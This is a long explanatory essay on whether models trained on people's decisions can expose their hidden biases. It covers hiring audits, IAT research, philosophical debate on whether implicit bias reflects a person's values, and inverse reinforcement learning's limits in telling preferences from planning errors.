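People who don't notice their own bias might still recognise it in a summary of their decisions, and a model trained on those decisions can provide one. Suppose a selector grades applications on a 20-point scale and, without realising it, takes half a point off women's grades. His grades for equally good applicants vary with a standard deviation of two points, because of his mood and the details of each file. The penalty is too small to notice in a single decision, and he can always find something in the file to explain a low grade. But across 400 men and 400 women of equal quality, the standard error of the difference in average grades is 2 × √(2/400), or about 0.14 points, so a half-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

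The employer could calculate those averages without a model, but real groups of applicants are rarely of equal quality, and a model can adjust for other differences that the files record. An auditor can also run the same file through the model twice, changing only what indicates the applicant's gender, as Collier did at St George's.

That test measures how the model treats the two versions. To draw a conclusion about the selector, the employer also needs to know that the model learned the difference in treatment from the selector's decisions.

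### The records an investigator needs

In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. When a manager rejects an applicant, a court has to infer his reasons. He may lie about them or not know them, and two candidates usually differ in enough ways to support an innocent explanation. An algorithm's developers must make explicit choices that a manager can leave vague, including which outcome to predict, which past cases to use and which inputs to allow. An investigator can examine these choices and then run the finished model on altered cases.

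To find discrimination using a trained model, an investigator needs the training data, the definition of the label, the list of inputs and a working copy of the model, since the code alone would reveal little about how the model treats people. A company has little reason to keep all this for someone who might sue it, so the argument that models can expose discrimination depends on rules that make companies keep these records and open them to inspection. Some laws now require audits of hiring tools. At St George's, Franglen's rules were explicit enough for investigators to see the penalties. In the Amazon case, the public still doesn't know what label the models learned to predict.

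The argument is most convincing when the algorithm helps make the decisions. It offers less support for judging the people whose decisions the model was trained on, because their reasons are still unrecorded.

### The same ratings under another name

Even if a model reproduces people's bias, they may not recognise it as their own. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) used nine experiments, with more than 6,000 participants in total, to test whether people see more bias in their own decisions when they believe an algorithm made them.

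Callahan (2024), in *Can the bias in algorithms help us see our own?*, describes the first experiment. Participants saw fictional Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host whose name was distinctively white or African American, and rated how likely they were to rent each one. The researchers then told them about earlier findings on how a host's race can affect such ratings. Finally, each participant saw a set of ratings and judged, on a scale of 1 to 7, how likely it was that bias had influenced them. The ratings came in one of four forms:

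- the participant's own ratings, correctly labelled
- the participant's own ratings, presented as an algorithm's
- the participant's own ratings, presented as another person's
- the ratings of a real algorithm based on the participant's preferences

Participants saw more bias in ratings they believed came from an algorithm or another person, even when the ratings were their own. Further experiments with ratings of Airbnb hosts and ride-hailing drivers produced the same pattern for age, gender and attractiveness. Morewedge writes in Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows* that the pattern also held among participants who belonged to the disadvantaged group, such as women judging gender bias.

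Morewedge's main explanation is the *bias blind spot*, people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. When people check their own decisions, they try to remember whether they thought about race or gender, and if they don't remember it, they conclude they were fair. They can't inspect another person's thoughts or an algorithm's workings, so they judge those by the pattern of results. *Humans' Bias Blind Spot and Its Societal Significance*, a review, attributes the blind spot both to this difference in evidence and to the wish to think well of oneself. In one of the nine experiments, the participants with the largest blind spots also showed the largest difference between how they judged themselves and how they judged algorithms.

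Two results from Celiktutan and colleagues count against the alternative explanation that people distrust algorithms in general, though Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) cite a large literature on algorithms' failings, including their failure to win trust. Participants saw as much bias in other people's decisions as in those of algorithms. They were also more likely to think that a factor had influenced the algorithm than that it had influenced them only if it was one most people don't want to admit using, such as race. There was no such difference for legitimate factors, such as star ratings.

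Identical ratings contain the same amount of bias whoever made them, so when participants judged them differently depending on the label, their judgments under at least one label must have been wrong. The comparison alone doesn't show which label that was. In one experiment, the researchers offered a cash bonus to participants whose judgments matched those of someone else who had seen the same ratings. This gave participants a reason to answer seriously, but it rewarded agreement rather than accuracy.

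The final experiment gives some reason to think that people were too lenient with themselves. Participants could correct the ratings they had just judged. All of these ratings were their own, but the researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced them. Those participants were more likely to make corrections, and their final ratings were less biased. The experiment measured changes to ratings that participants had already made, so it doesn't show that they would rate the next set of hosts more fairly. In *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (Advanced Science News, 2024), Morewedge suggests using the method in training against bias, but acknowledges that the research is at an early stage.

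### Word associations and defendants' faces

Models can also reveal patterns that people haven't been told to look for. An early example used *word embeddings*, which give each word a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used embeddings built from about 840 billion words of web text to imitate the implicit association test. In that test, people sort names and words using two keys, and researchers compare their speed when white names share a key with pleasant words with their speed when Black names do.

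Caliskan and colleagues replaced speed with the closeness of the words' numbers. For each name *w*, they calculated

*s*(*w*) = average closeness to pleasant words − average closeness to unpleasant words.

They then subtracted the average score of the African American names from that of the European American names and divided the result by the standard deviation across all the names, which gave an effect size of 1.41. The original test on people gave 1.17, but the two aren't directly comparable because the first reflects variation among names and the second reflects variation among people. With names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the embeddings gave 1.50.

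The same research found a correlation of 0.90 between the closeness of an occupation's name to female words and the percentage of women in that occupation. An association between "nurse" and "woman" may therefore come from accurate statements about who works as a nurse, from prejudice, or from both. The text also came from a vast number of writers, so the embeddings can't show any one writer's bias.

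In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan trained a model to predict from mugshots alone which defendants judges would jail. The mugshots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the judges' decisions.

A prediction from pixels doesn't identify which facial features matter. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore generated pairs of artificial faces that were alike except for changes that made the model more or less likely to predict jail. They asked people to describe the differences, then had others rate real mugshots for the features those people named. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or had fuller faces. Neither demographic differences nor the facial traits already known to psychologists explained these patterns, and people who worked in the courts had not anticipated them.

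Few judges would say that a tidy appearance is a good reason to release someone. Still, the photographs don't prove that judges reacted to grooming itself. A defendant who looks dishevelled in a mugshot may also have been drunk or ill at the hearing, and the judge may have responded to that. The model gave researchers a hypothesis they could test in other ways.

### Accusing the wrong people

A model can also show a group difference that its labels don't contain. The admissions model that Isley and colleagues trained on undistorted scores favoured women, probably because of omitted-variable bias. A university that took this as evidence of its admissions officers' own bias would have wrongly accused them of favouring women.

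Morewedge makes a similar inference about Amazon. He says in Callahan's article that if its algorithm had a gender bias, "it's because Amazon's managers were biased in their ...". Callahan adds that women made up 39% of Amazon's workforce in 2015, but that figure can't show how managers treated women without the proportion of women among the applicants. If women had made up 30% of applicants, a workforce that was 39% female would suggest that managers had favoured them. Amazon's managers may well have been biased, but the algorithm's penalties don't prove that they were.

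The opposite mistake is also possible, because biased decisions can produce a model that looks fair or even favours the group that managers treated unfairly.

The Airbnb experiments largely avoided these problems because the researchers chose which names went with which listings and could prevent a host's race from being linked to the quality of the property. An employer has no such control over its real applicants, so the model's output needs a further check, such as an audit of the recruiters.

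A summary of one person's decisions can also mislead by chance. Suppose someone with no racial bias rates ten equally good listings, five from white hosts and five from Black hosts, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the gap between the two groups' averages is 1.5 × √(2/5), or 0.95. About three times in ten, this person would see a gap of at least one point in either direction. An employer that wanted to confront a recruiter with such a gap would need many more decisions and would have to report the uncertainty with the result.

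### Blaming the algorithm

People may find it easier to see bias in an algorithm because they don't feel responsible for it. Morewedge writes that seeing bias in an algorithm is less threatening, and that people blame the algorithm even when it learned from their own choices. The participants in the final experiment were correcting what they thought were an algorithm's mistakes. A participant could do this conscientiously and still believe his own ratings had been fair.

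An organisation may face less pressure to change when the discrimination comes from an algorithm. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* reports experiments on gender discrimination in hiring. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, partly because they were less inclined to attribute a prejudiced motive to the algorithm. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible.

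Explaining where a model's bias came from can affect people differently. Lima and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 716 participants information about injustice in past hiring. This made members of historically advantaged groups view discriminatory algorithms less favourably, but members of disadvantaged groups viewed them more favourably. A company that showed its staff a biased model and explained the history behind it therefore couldn't assume that they would all draw the same lesson.

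### When recruiters follow the model

A biased model can also make its users more biased if they treat its output as advice. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a 2024 experiment with 260 people, participants reviewed job applicants using biased or unbiased recommendations. About 60% did not notice the bias. In the Airbnb experiments, by contrast, the researchers told participants which bias to look for.

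People may also fail to notice that such advice has changed their judgment. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with an accurate, a biased or a noisy algorithm. They reported that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the biased algorithm increased their bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy. This comparison comes from a perceptual task, so the effect could be larger or smaller in hiring, where people have their own opinions about the candidates.

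In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested résumé screening more directly by asking 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems with different racial biases. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The biased choices evidently came from the advice, since participants had shown no overall preference without it. The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters. Taking an implicit association test beforehand made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and status.

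An employer can reduce this risk by showing recruiters a model of their past decisions but withholding its scores for current applicants until the recruiters have decided. It can also hide the applicants' group membership. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) discusses such *deliberate ignorance* as a way to shield people, institutions and algorithms from bias. Blinding doesn't require recruiters to accept that they are biased. It may also work better on people than on models, since the physicians in Adam and colleagues' study could barely guess patients' race from redacted notes.

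## Does an unconscious bias express what a person values?

A manager who sincerely opposes racial discrimination may still call back fewer Black applicants than white applicants with the same qualifications. A model that learns this bias from her decisions has learned either one of her values or one of her mistakes. Psychologists have tried to measure such biases without asking people about them, and philosophers disagree about whether the biases reflect what people value.

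### Measuring a bias without asking about it

The most widely used measure is the *Implicit Association Test* (IAT), the two-key sorting test that Caliskan and colleagues imitated with word embeddings. In half of the version about gender and careers, male names and career words share one key, and female names and family words share the other. In the other half, the names swap keys. If the participant is faster in the first half, researchers infer that she links men with careers and women with family. The usual score is

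*D* = (average time with the unstereotypical pairing − average time with the stereotypical pairing) / standard deviation of her response times.

With averages of 900 and 780 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 300, *D* would be 0.4.

Greenwald and Lai (2019), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, compare 732,881 people's scores on the race version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT) with their answers to a direct question. The average preference for white people was 0.31 standard deviations in the answers and 0.86 on the IAT. The IAT figure depends on the assumption that people who respond equally fast in both halves of the test have no preference. Greenwald and Lai admit that this assumption is a leap, though they cite unpublished evidence for it.

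It is only partly right to call what the IAT measures unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) separates three things a person might know: what her associations are, where they came from, and how they affect her behaviour. Most people seem to know something about what their associations are. In research by Adam Hahn and colleagues, participants predicted their own IAT results fairly well. In other experiments, participants who believed that researchers could detect inaccurate answers gave self-reports that were closer to their scores, so reluctance to admit a preference may explain part of the gap between the test and self-report. A manager might notice some unease at an unfamiliar name without realising that it affects whom she calls.

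An individual's score also changes a good deal from one test to the next. Across 58 estimates, Greenwald and Lai put the correlation between a first and a later score at 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve and a manager scores one standard deviation above the average, she scores higher than 84% of people. Her expected score next time is half a standard deviation above the average, and she has about a 28% chance of scoring below the average. Greenwald and Lai consider the test reliable enough for studying correlations across many people but problematic for diagnosing individuals.

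### Do the scores predict discrimination, or cause it?

Estimates of how well the IAT predicts behaviour have fallen as researchers have collected more studies. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis by Greenwald and others, found an average correlation of 0.274 for the IAT and 0.361 for self-report across many topics. For racial discrimination, the IAT predicted behaviour better than self-report did, with correlations of 0.236 and 0.117 (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015).

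Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, considered only studies of race and ethnicity and found a correlation of about 0.14 for the IAT. They concluded that the test gives "little insight into who will discriminate against whom", and no more than self-report does (quoted in Replication Index's *The (lacking) predictive validity of the race IAT*, 2019). In a later reply to Greenwald's group, *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, they argued that all the meta-analyses support this conclusion.

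The largest of these meta-analyses, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), covers 36,071 people and many kinds of discrimination. Greenwald and Lai give its average correlation between IAT scores and discrimination as 0.097. If both measures follow bell curves, someone who scores above the median on the IAT has about a 53% chance of also being above the median in discrimination, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Unreliable measurement explains only part of why the correlation is so weak. The standard correction for the IAT's instability, dividing by √0.50, raises it to just 0.14.

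Kurdi and colleagues warn that any single average would mislead because the results vary so much. They expect 90% of correlations between implicit bias and behavior to fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The average correlation was 0.37 in thirteen studies with several strengths, such as using the standard IAT and measuring how participants treated two groups instead of one, and 0.02 in six studies that were weak in these respects. A manager choosing between Black and white applicants is also dealing with two groups, so the link may be stronger in hiring than the overall average suggests. But the typical study had only 40 participants, too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43.

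A correlation also doesn't show whether the associations cause the behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing people's scores and checking whether their behaviour changes too. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, most of them about relations between social groups, with 87,418 participants in total. Giving participants a goal that worked against the bias lowered scores by 0.29 standard deviations. Weakening the associations directly lowered scores by 0.23 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.10. In the 63 samples with enough data to test the link, Forscher and colleagues found no sign that changes in scores led to changes in behaviour.

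This counts against the idea that the associations cause discrimination, but it is not decisive. About 84% of the samples came from a single session with no test beforehand, 82% consisted entirely of university students, and only one in six included any measure of behaviour. The changes may also have been too brief to matter. Greenwald and Lai describe research with 6,321 people in which eight methods lowered scores at first, but none of the reductions lasted more than a few days. They also consider an alternative, that the same influences shape both scores and behaviour. A manager who grew up in a segregated town might acquire certain associations and a habit of passing over certain names, without either causing the other.

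### A bias in the person or in the situation

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks the problems are serious enough to cast doubt on the whole idea of implicit bias. In *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research* (2021), he criticises the measures' validity, reliability and power to predict behaviour, as well as the evidence that implicit attitudes cause anything. In a guest post on Daily Nous, *Implicit Attitudes, Science, and Philosophy*, he adds that nearly 25 years of work have not addressed these shortcomings.

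According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Machery thinks a racist attitude is a tendency to display a certain mix of feelings, associations, impulses and beliefs. The Implicit Association Test measures only the associations, so on this account a high score would not be enough to make someone a racist.

Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical “Anomalies”?*, reply that the findings are anomalies only for certain accounts, which researchers have long disputed. Unstable scores are a serious problem for the view that the IAT detects a fixed, hidden attitude, but less of a problem if it records a quick response that depends partly on the circumstances. The reply is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives little support to the claim that one test can reveal what a particular manager really thinks of Black applicants.

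Keith Payne and colleagues go further and attribute most implicit bias to situations. They compare it to the wave at a baseball game, where a spectator's seat and the position of the wave predict whether he will stand up better than his opinion of waves does. This could explain why white Americans' average scores in each state hardly changed over ten years, even though individual scores vary over weeks. However, averaging alone would produce much of that pattern. If chance moves each person's score by 0.7 standard deviations, it moves the average of 10,000 people by only 0.007. Greenwald and Lai report objections that Payne's group gave too little weight to stable differences between people, and note that the group had not yet identified the situations responsible.

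The situational view is easier to apply to hiring, where an employer can change the situation. Kline and colleagues found smaller racial gaps in callbacks at companies that handled recruitment centrally. The same manager might show less bias at such a company, though these companies may differ in other ways too. The audits of employers measured callbacks directly, so doubts about the IAT don't weaken the evidence that employers discriminate, but they do make it harder to attribute that discrimination to a hidden attitude in each manager's mind.

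### The case that the bias is not among her values

Someone who believes in the manager's sincerity could argue as follows:

1. A person's values include only what she would endorse after careful thought, knowing the relevant facts.
2. The manager would not endorse treating Black applicants worse.
3. So the bias is not among her values.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who disagrees with it has to reject at least one of them.

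The first premise fits the way people think about other unwanted behaviour. Lighting a cigarette does not prove that a smoker who is trying to quit values smoking. The words "knowing the relevant facts" matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people set insurance premiums for imaginary neighbourhoods. They accepted risk as a reason to charge some areas more, but not if they learned that the risk was correlated with the areas' racial composition. What they would endorse therefore depended on whether they knew about the correlation. However, they had nothing to lose by changing their minds, whereas a manager might have something to lose.

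The philosopher Angela Smith offers a reason to reject the first premise. She argues that our attitudes reflect on us when they rest on our *evaluative judgments*, our judgments about what counts as a reason for what. A person's stated beliefs don't settle what she treats as a reason. The manager says an applicant's name is irrelevant, but if the name repeatedly makes an application seem weaker to her, she may still be treating race as a reason.

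Smith's view is one of several theories of *attribution*, which ask whether an action reflects on the person herself. Some philosophers say that such actions express her *deep self*, meaning her fundamental outlook on what is good or important. Others locate the deep self in her *cares*, the things that move her emotionally and motivate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing work by Michael Brownstein, treats it as an open question whether implicit biases reflect people's cares.

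The second premise is also open to doubt. Some philosophers think a person can hold contradictory beliefs that guide her conduct in different contexts. If so, the manager might sincerely reject the bias when she talks about hiring and accept it when she reads résumés. Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because they respond to reasons in some ways but not in others. The manager might also endorse each decision to turn down an applicant because she sees it as something else, such as a preference for the more polished résumé. She cannot reject the overall pattern until she has seen it, so nobody yet knows how she would respond to it.

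### Values as patterns of attention and action

On a rival view, a person's values are the stable patterns in what she notices, feels and does. Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a similar view of belief and other attitudes, which he treats as bundles of *dispositions*, or tendencies to speak, think, feel and act in certain ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jordan, who says that women make good philosophers but never reads their work. She has only some of the dispositions that go with the belief. Schwitzgebel would call her an "in-between" believer, and on his view there is no further fact about what she really believes.

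If this applied to values, sincere speech would be only part of the evidence for what a person values. A person who values equal treatment also tends to notice when everyone on a shortlist is white, to feel uncomfortable about it, and to call back equally good applicants at equal rates. Our manager does some of these things, so she values equal treatment to some extent.

One objection is that the view merely redescribes her conduct. If having a value partly means acting in a certain way, the value can't do much to explain why she acts that way. The view also requires the patterns to be stable. A single IAT score isn't stable enough, but a callback gap that persists over thousands of applications could be.

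Tamar Gendler accepts that people often act against their professed beliefs, but attributes this to a mental state other than belief, which she calls *alief*. An alief combines how something appears to a person, a feeling about it and an impulse to act. Someone with a phobia of spiders can know that a spider is harmless and still jump back. Similarly, a manager may believe that race is irrelevant but have an alief in which an unfamiliar name on a résumé makes them uneasy and inclined to move on to the next one. Gendler says that aliefs, unlike ordinary beliefs, typically do not change when a person learns something new. Critics doubt that the states she calls aliefs are all of one kind.

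Brownstein and Alex Madva think such responses can adapt, much as a skill improves with practice, although logic has little effect on them. In some experiments, people formed the same implicit attitude whether they received a piece of information or its negation. If Brownstein and Madva are right, the manager probably can't reason her way out of the bias but may be able to overcome it through training.

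### Blame without endorsement

A person can be responsible for a bias that doesn't reflect her values, just as a driver who values safety is still responsible for not checking his mirrors. Philosophers therefore ask separately whether a bias is attributable to a person and whether she is to blame for it.

Jennifer Saul argues that we should not blame a person for a bias she is completely unaware of, if it comes solely from living in a sexist culture. These conditions are demanding, since many people seem to have some idea of their own associations. Jules Holroyd considers whether the excuse might instead be that a person does not know how the bias affects her behaviour. She points out that people are unaware of the effects of many of their mental states, so if such unawareness were always an excuse, it would excuse far more than bias.

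Holroyd also rejects the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control immediately. Nobody can learn a foreign language in an afternoon, but we can still hold a person responsible for not having learned one. People have what she calls long-range, indirect control over such things. A manager who can't stop herself from reacting to a name may still be able to arrange her work so that she doesn't see names.

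According to Levy, when a person becomes aware of an ordinary attitude, it becomes *integrated*, meaning that it joins her other beliefs and aims in guiding what she does. He argues that implicit attitudes do not become integrated even when she knows their content, and that she is therefore not directly responsible for what they cause.

Others ask what the manager should have known. Natalia Washington and Daniel Kelly imagine two people with the same psychology who sincerely believe in equality and have never heard of implicit bias. One evaluates résumés in 1980 and the other in 2014. Washington and Kelly blame only the second, because by 2014 he could and should have known about his likely biases. This argument is harder to apply to any individual because the IAT predicts behavior weakly, but he would also have had warning from the audits of employers.

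### Three managers with the same record

Suppose three managers each call back 10% of white applicants and 7% of equally qualified Black applicants, over enough applications to rule out chance. All three say that race should not matter.

- The lying manager privately prefers white employees and says otherwise to keep her job.
- The unaware manager means what she says and has never seen her figures.
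- The informed manager saw her figures a year ago, accepted them and said sincerely that she was sorry. She could have had an assistant cover the names, at a cost of about an hour a week, but she changed nothing.

The philosophers did not discuss these managers, but their views imply roughly the following answers to whether the bias is among each manager's values.

| View | Lying manager | Unaware manager | Informed manager |
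|---|---|---|---|
| Values are what a person would endorse | Yes | No, if she would reject the bias on seeing her figures | No, if her regret is genuine |
| Values are patterns of speech, feeling and action (Schwitzgebel) | Mostly | Partly | Partly, but more than for the unaware manager |
| Values show in what a person treats as a reason (Smith) | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Aliefs can conflict with beliefs (Gendler) | Yes, her beliefs support it | No, it is an alief | No for her reaction to names, but an alief does not explain a year of inaction |

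The theories agree that the lying manager's bias expresses what she values, because her private opinion matches her conduct. The only evidence against this is her public statements, which are false.

The endorsement view and Schwitzgebel's view differ on the unaware manager because they give different weight to her sincerity. On the endorsement view, whether the bias expresses her values depends on what she would do after seeing her figures. One unaware manager might cover the names the next day, while another might do nothing for a year, yet their words and records could be identical before they see the figures. On Schwitzgebel's view, what she would do matters less, because we can already describe her as partly valuing equal treatment. That description is probably more accurate, but it leaves unclear whether her employer should treat the gap as her preference or her error.

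Saul would excuse the unaware manager from blame if she met both conditions. Washington and Kelly might not, if she works at a time when recruiters should know about the problem. Ordinary opinion seems closer to Saul's view. In a 2010 study by Daryl Cameron and colleagues, people were less willing to hold a man morally responsible for discrimination when it came from a dislike he didn't know he had.

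The informed manager is the hardest case for the endorsement view. She has the relevant facts and a year to think about them, and she still sincerely says that she rejects the bias. If what a person sincerely says determines her values, this manager has the same values as one who covered the names at once. That seems wrong, because the two managers made different choices with the same information.

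Her inaction doesn't prove that she values treating Black applicants worse. She may value equal treatment but care about it less than about an hour of an assistant's time each week, in which case the record shows how little she will give up for equality. Or she may care about it more than that but keep putting the task off out of weakness of will, and then the record shows less about her values. A year of inaction makes the first explanation more plausible, though it would be weaker evidence if covering the names had taken 20 hours a week or required permission from a hostile boss.

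It is easier to assign blame if we separate her reaction to a name from her decision to leave the names visible. Levy could hold that she isn't directly responsible for the reaction, because knowing about it hasn't given her control over it. Saul's excuse no longer applies to her, and on Holroyd's account she had indirect control because she could have covered the names. An employer could blame her for doing nothing for a year without deciding whether the reaction expresses her values.

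If the company asked the three managers to write down their values, they might all write the same statement, and an algorithm given only their callbacks would have the same record for each.

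## Can values be told apart from biases by watching conduct?

An algorithm that is given only the callbacks of the lying, unaware and informed managers has to draw the same conclusion about all three. That conclusion depends on what the algorithm's designers assume about how people turn what they want into decisions.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm instead takes an agent's conduct and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

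As *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes, these methods assume that people choose well apart from random error. A common version is

P(action) ∝ e^(β*Q*),

where *Q* is the total reward that the person can expect after taking the action, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is very large she almost always takes the best action.

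### A lapse that looks like a wish

Someone who errs only at random will still take the better option more often than the worse one, but a systematic lapse can make the worse option the more frequent choice. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets smoking. Suppose she smokes on 95 of the 100 occasions when she could. The formula then gives smoking an advantage of ln(95/5)/β, or 2.94/β. Changing β changes the size of the advantage but not its direction, so the algorithm infers that she wants to smoke, and it also predicts her future smoking very well.

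Evans and colleagues dealt with this by building particular lapses into the model. One was temptation, which they represented by dividing the value of a reward *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 today and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later the values are 100 and 55, and she takes the $100.

In one simulated example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Adding temptation to the model narrowly reverses this conclusion, giving a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

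The method can identify temptation because the researchers included it in the list of possible lapses. To interpret a hiring record in the same way, someone would first have to decide that racial bias is a lapse rather than something a manager might want.

### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an algorithm could work out people's lapses and wants together, without such a list. They describe a person by two things: a reward function *R*, and a *planner* *p*, the process, with all its errors and biases, that turns the reward function into conduct. The result is a *policy* π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

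*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer can see π at best and has to recover both *p* and *R* from it. This is like learning that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to identify them. The first could be any nonzero number, because dividing 12 by it always gives a second number that fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner produces π from *R*. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. A person's conduct alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

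They also give three pairs that fit every possible policy:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the second pair's rewards made negative

They call these pairs degenerate, because nobody would accept them as an account of a person's values.

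Watching for longer doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The problem is worse than the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. Even if a person chooses well apart from random error, more than one reward function will fit her conduct, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. But those reward functions all rank courses of action the same way in the setting where the observer watched her, whereas the rankings can differ completely when the planner is unknown.

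### Four readings of one manager

Suppose a manager repeatedly chooses between a candidate from group A and one from group B, whose test scores accurately measure merit. She hires the candidate from group A unless the other scores more than five points higher. At least four readings fit this record. The last two columns show whom an assistant would hire if it adopted each reading and tried to give the manager what she wanted.

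| What she wants | How she plans | Equal scores | B ahead by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit, plus As (worth five points) | Well | A | A |
| Merit only | She overrates As by five points | Either | B |
| Weak candidates, and Bs | Perversely, choosing what she wants least | B | B |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule, whatever she wants | Either | Either |

An auditor who swapped the names on the files would find the five-point advantage, but all four readings predict that result. Hiding the names wouldn't distinguish the readings either, because on every one of them the manager would then hire the candidate with the higher score. If she refused to hide the names, that would fit a wish to hire As, but it would also fit a manager who wants to hire only on merit and doesn't know that the names affect her.

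*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) extends this kind of result by proving that if a bias is a fixed distortion, a biased user of an AI system and an unbiased user in a rescaled environment will act identically, however long one watches them. The manager's five points look like such a distortion, since they could come from what she wants or from how she sees the candidates. But for confirmation bias, which depends on what the person already believes, an observer who can intervene in the environment can tell the two users apart.

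*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) shows a limit on how accurate any method based only on such a record can be. Suppose a program must classify the manager as the first or second kind in the table. The record is the same in both cases, so the program answers "first" with the same probability, *q*, in both. It is right with probability *q* if she is the first kind and at most 1 − *q* if she is the second. These probabilities can't both be above a half, so in at least one case the program is wrong at least half the time.

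With real records, the manager may also have chosen well using information nobody wrote down. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that missing information can make near-optimal decisions look like mistakes. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions optimal. For callbacks, a correspondence audit can rule out unrecorded information as the explanation.

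### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Two of the manager's readings look contrived, so one might expect this rule to eliminate them.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that favoring simpler explanations of conduct doesn't separate values from biases. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. If a program describes the simplest pair that fits a policy π, adding the short instruction "apply this planner to this reward" makes it describe π. Other short instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do π", then turn that description of π into each of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair.

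If a planner and reward fit a person's conduct, so does the pair with both reversed, in which she wants the exact opposite and the planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. Describing the reversed pair takes only two extra minus signs, so it is almost as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a sensible account would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The proof's result also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible account had the shortest description, but the choice of values would then be made in choosing the language.

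The two interpretations of the manager's conduct that people would take seriously are about equally simple. Each contains one number, five, and they differ only in whether that number describes what she wants or what she perceives.

### Learning the planner from data

An algorithm could learn how people plan if researchers supplied some assumptions. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to model how simulated agents planned their moves around a grid containing seven squares with rewards or penalties. Some of the agents had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The researchers assumed that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal or that researchers already know what it wants in some of the tasks.

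Each method's score was the share of the available reward that a machine would collect if it acted on the inferred reward function. The average score across all the agents was 67% when the method assumed perfect choices and 80% when it assumed random error. The average rose to about 90% when the network learned from tasks with known rewards, and to roughly 85% when the network started as a near-optimal planner and learned from there.

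Without that starting point, the method recovered only about 3% of the reward. Yet it correctly predicted an optimal agent's moves on new maps 72% of the time, while no other method got above 64%. The 3% figure was the same for all twelve kinds of agent, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on which agent the network had watched. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows for this, because it shows that a method can predict an agent's conduct well and still get wrong what the agent wants.

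These were small simulations, and the neural network itself introduced error. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the reward, while the network that learned from known rewards recovered about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the biases was smaller than this loss.

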